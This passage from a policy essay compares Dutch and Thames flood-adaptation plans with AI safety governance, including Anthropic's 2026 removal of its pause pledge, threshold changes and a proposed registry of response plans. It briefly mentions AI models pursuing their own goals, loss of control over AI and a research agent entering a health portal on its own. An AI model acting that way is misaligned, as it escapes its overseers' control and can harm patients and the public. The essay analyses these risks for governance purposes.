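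The researchers tried this on the IJsselmeer, a lake that stores much of the Netherlands' fresh water. They defined success as 100 years with no floods, no damage to nature, and water shortages no more than about once every ten years. They estimated that the existing policy would last about 30 years. The table shows some of the actions that could extend or replace that policy.

| Action | Sell-by date | Relative cost |
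|---|---|---|
| Let the lake's level vary more | 2030–2040 | Little or none |
| Raise the lake by 0.1 metres | 2050–2060 | Little or none |
| Use water more efficiently | 2050–2070 | Some |
| Raise the lake by 0.6 metres in spring | 2070–2090 | Some |
| Grow crops that tolerate salt or drought | After 2100 | Higher |
| Raise the lake by 1.1 metres in spring | After 2100 | Higher |

The resulting plan starts with flexible lake levels and more efficient water use. A much higher lake isn't needed before about 2080, but the government would adopt planning rules now so that new buildings don't rule it out. People who wanted government control, environmental protection or free markets preferred different later routes, but all of them could accept more efficient water use as a start.

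The sell-by date also depends on the target. Newer modelling suggested that the pathways on the map would limit shortages to about once in 100 years. Under the less demanding target of once in ten years, the existing policy might last about 50 years instead of 30. A reader who saw only the two dates could think the policy had become more durable, when the difference came from the target. Haasnoot and colleagues also warn that policymakers sometimes keep targets vague, which makes it hard to tell whether an action is working.

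The Dutch case relied on expert judgement and many simplifying assumptions. It shows that planners can use the method, but not that the resulting plans work better than others.

### How the Thames plan changes

The Thames Estuary 2100 Plan has used a similar approach since 2012. It benefits 1.42 million people and 586,000 homes, according to the Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach*. The agency checks a set of indicators every five years and updates the plan every ten. It has kept roughly to that schedule, checking the indicators in 2016 and 2021 and updating the plan in 2023. The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023) dates a summary of the 15-year check to August 2026.

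The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016) explains that some of the indicators show whether the plan is managing flood risk adequately, and others show whether the estuary is changing in unexpected ways. An AI plan needs both kinds. If hospitals repair flaws on time but break-ins rise, the assumption about attackers may be wrong.

One of the plan's assumptions is that the Thames Barrier, which closes to keep high tides out of London, will stay reliable. The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* explains that higher seas mean more closures, and that too many closures leave too little time for maintenance. Raising the riverside defences upstream would let the agency leave the barrier open for some higher tides.

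The 2021 check covered ten indicators and found that the estuary's sea level was rising faster than ever before (University of Southampton, *Thames Estuary report highlights changes over decade*, 2021). The agency's updated plan brought major work on London's defences forward by 15 years (Stone, *London flood defence plan brought forward by 15 years*). This looks like real adaptation, because the agency gave itself an earlier deadline after the evidence got worse, which it would have had no reason to do if it only wanted to look successful.

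Changing a deadline doesn't fund the work, however. The plan's advisory group wrote to Thérèse Coffey, then environment secretary, asking for a long-term funding solution and for the plan to have legal force in spatial planning, according to UK Climate Risk's *TE2100 Advisory Group*.

### Where AI differs from the sea

The Dutch planners worked with scenarios in which the sea rises between 35 and 85 centimetres by 2100. A check every five years is frequent enough for a rise that slow. If AI hacking ability kept doubling every 4.7 months, it would grow about 7,000-fold between checks.

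Sea level is also much easier to measure than AI capability. A tide gauge works the same way however high the water gets, whereas AI tests stop being useful once models pass all of them. Two models, for example, got through AISI's hardest simulated network the first time it was used. Officials can't reliably extend a trend if they have to replace the tests every few months.

Water planners also have trouble measuring extremes. Haasnoot and colleagues note that river floods vary so much from year to year that a few decades of records may not show whether they are getting worse. They suggest tracking things that change gradually and are easy to count, such as the area of farmland and the crops on it. For AI, a government could count how many working days developers give its evaluators, or how many hospitals can run without their computers.

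AI safety plans differ from Dutch flood plans in two ways besides measurement. The sea rises at the same rate wherever the trigger is set, but a developer that would have to pause at a certain threshold has a reason not to find that its model has reached it. Dutch engineers also know how to raise a dike, while an AI plan may call for a safeguard that nobody knows how to build. Anthropic cited both problems when it rewrote its safety policy in 2026.

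### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, required the company to have stricter safeguards in place if a model became capable enough to be dangerous in a certain way, such as by helping people make biological weapons. If the safeguards weren't ready, the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

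Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, dropped this pledge. One of several reasons Anthropic (2026) gave was that the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time the trials finished.

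Anthropic also wrote that governments had acted slowly, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that some of the safeguards it expected to need were beyond any single company's ability. For example, it cited a RAND report that called protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". Anthropic argued that if one company paused alone, developers with weaker protections would set the pace.

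In place of the pledge, the company now publishes a roadmap of safety goals that it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared". It also publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It kept its existing safeguards and promised to maintain them whatever its competitors do.

### Telling adaptation from retreat

An outsider can ask whether a change rests on new evidence, whether it came just as the old rule was about to cause trouble, and whether anyone could still show a failure under the new rule. Anthropic publishes past versions of its plan with reasons for the changes, so outsiders can apply these tests to several of those changes.

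| Change | Evidence of adaptation | Evidence of retreat |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024: the interval between full evaluations goes from three months to six | Anthropic argued that rushed tests were worse | It had just missed the three-month deadline by three days |
| May 2025: a security standard stops covering some insiders who might steal a model | Anthropic argued that the threats in question didn't depend much on theft by insiders | It put the standard into effect for the first time that month |
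| February 2026: the pledge to pause goes | Anthropic explained the change openly and kept its existing safeguards | The company promises less in the same circumstances |
| April 2026: the company updates its roadmap of safety goals | Anthropic had met two goals, and replaced one of them with more detailed goals | None obvious, though the company judged its own success |

The missed deadline in 2024 is the most useful of these for governments. Anthropic disclosed that it was three days late under the old rule before it applied the new one, so readers could see both the failure and the change. They could also ask later whether the extra time had produced better tests.

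The timing in February 2026 counts against Anthropic. Under one of its old thresholds, if a model could fully automate the work of a junior researcher, the company had to make a case that it had dealt with the risk of such models pursuing their own goals. On 10 February, Anthropic announced that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, was below the threshold, but that it was getting harder to rule out that a model had crossed it. Two weeks later, the new policy removed the threshold. In the company's defence, it had already published a report on that risk for Opus 4.6, although its policy didn't yet require one.

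The reasons are mixed too. Ambiguous test results are evidence about the thresholds and justify redesigning them. Competition is a different kind of reason, because a model doesn't become safer when a rival builds a similar one. Firstpost reports that Anthropic cited "heightened competition" in a statement about dropping the pledge. A government that loosened its rules because other countries had none would be making the same argument. It may be a good one, but outsiders should record the result as a weaker commitment.

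Anthropic's old pledge was also weaker than it looked, so the company and its critics had been judging the policy against different promises. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that a footnote let the company lower its safeguards if competitors didn't adopt similar ones. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, accepts in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people could easily think the promise was binding, and that Anthropic is responsible for this. One critic replied to his post on LessWrong that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding.

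The AI governance researchers Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to see it more favourably. They thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause in any case, and that an honest policy was better than one the company wouldn't follow. They also thought the old policy discouraged the company from declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could have been very damaging. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, criticises the company for giving up on hard commitments but agrees that breaking one openly is better than breaking it silently.

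These are good arguments for the way Anthropic made the change, but they don't make up for what outsiders lost. Before, outsiders could have accused the company of breaking its word if it released a dangerous model without the required safeguards. Now it can publish a report that describes a high risk, explain why it is going ahead anyway, and still comply with its policy. Outsiders get more information, including about some models used only inside the company, but Anthropic sets its own goals and grades its own progress.

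Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from July, still commits the company to delaying a highly capable model as needed if Anthropic has a clear lead over competitors, or if all its main competitors have shown that they can contain catastrophic risks and Anthropic hasn't matched them. The company will also "strive to avoid" weakening its goals simply because it can't achieve them. This is the right rule for preventing retreat, but nobody outside the company has to agree that Anthropic has followed it. The chief executive and another senior official propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the company's oversight trust.

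Anthropic has also rewritten its threshold for automated research three times in 2026, which makes the threshold hard to apply. In the July version, Anthropic's models cross it if they could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. They also cross it if AI capabilities improve at twice the fastest sustained rate seen before AI contributed much to research, and automated research is a plausible cause. METR's finding that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace by October can't establish whether the second condition has been met, because METR measured only well-defined tasks.

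### Preparing for failure instead of forecasting it

A plan that depends less on forecasts needs fewer revisions. Mengesha argues that AI companies' safety policies focus on preventing harm but neglect what happens when prevention fails. He recommends looking for actions that would work in many possible futures instead of choosing the best action for the most likely one.

Suppose a government requires hospitals to be able to treat patients for 72 hours without their computer networks, and tests this with unannounced drills. If 60 of 200 hospitals pass in 2027 and 180 pass in 2029, the country is better prepared, whether the next attack comes from a criminal, a foreign state or an uncontrolled AI agent. Officials could keep the same target as models got better at hacking, unless attacks began to last for weeks or to hit so many hospitals at once that patients had nowhere else to go.

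Mengesha's main proposal is a public registry of response plans. An independent panel would write scenarios, and developers, cloud companies, hospitals and government agencies would each file a plan covering what they would do, what would trigger it and what resources they had set aside. A public authority would compare the plans and might discover, for instance, that a cloud company would respond to an attack by shutting down the computers that hold a hospital's backup records. Companies could also post a bond that they would lose if they didn't act as promised.

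The registry would make promises easier to judge, because each one would have a date and a stated trigger. But it would depend on somebody thinking of the right scenarios, and few planners in 2025 would have written one about a research agent that entered a health portal on its own. Mengesha also acknowledges that companies have little reason to take part, because they would bear the costs while everyone shared the benefits. He wants governments to reward good plans, for example with access to public contracts.

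The paper itself shows how quickly writing about AI can go out of date. It appeared in March 2026 and describes developers' policies as containing firm commitments to halt, but Anthropic had dropped its pledge a month earlier.

Resilience can help a hospital recover from three days without its network, but it can't replace prevention for the worst harms, such as the release of an engineered virus or a permanent loss of control over AI, which can't be undone. Mengesha agrees that prevention should still come first for such risks. Resilience is nonetheless a good place for governments to start because many of its measures are useful under almost any forecast. Mazarr and Agachi similarly want "no-regret" steps to be the foundation of an American strategy.

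### What legislatures and companies pay for revision

Frequent revision takes up legislators' time. If parliament set ten AI rules to expire after two years each, it would have to hold five renewal votes a year on average, even if all ten worked well. It could avoid this by delegating more power to a regulator, but then voters would have less say, and members of parliament might not understand the changes well enough to object. A reasonable compromise is to let the regulator change numbers and test methods, but require a parliamentary vote to change a rule's intended outcome, the responsible body or the reporting duties.

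Companies want to know what the rules will be before they spend money on compliance. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) asks for "regulatory certainty" and for institutions that can update standards. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the outcome, but the two requests are compatible if standards change through a fixed process. For example, regulators could publish new testing rules every 1 March that take effect on 1 September, so developers would know the schedule without knowing what next year's rules will be.

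The drawback of six months' notice is that, if hacking ability doubles every 4.7 months, it will grow about 2.4-fold before the new rules take effect. A government could keep the long notice for routine changes and let urgent ones take effect at once, provided the urgent ones expire unless parliament confirms them.

OpenAI also wants a deadline for the government's evaluation of each model. If the testing centre missed it because it lacked staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty. This would give companies certainty, but an underfunded centre would let untested models through. A fairer version would let the centre extend the deadline once for a model that had already failed part of a test.

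Small companies suffer most from frequent changes. If each revision cost a developer £500,000 in new tests and paperwork, four a year would cost £2 million. That is a fifth of annual revenue for a company that brings in £10 million, but trivial for one that brings in £50 billion. Limiting the rules to frontier models would spare most small companies, and making routine changes only once a year would help the rest.

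Governments should generally be able to tighten safety rules faster than they loosen them, because a needless precaution is usually easier to reverse than a disaster. But rules that could only get tighter would keep imposing duties on harmless models, such as some of the video generators above the EU's compute threshold. The yearly review is a good time to remove such duties, after officials have published how the old rule performed.
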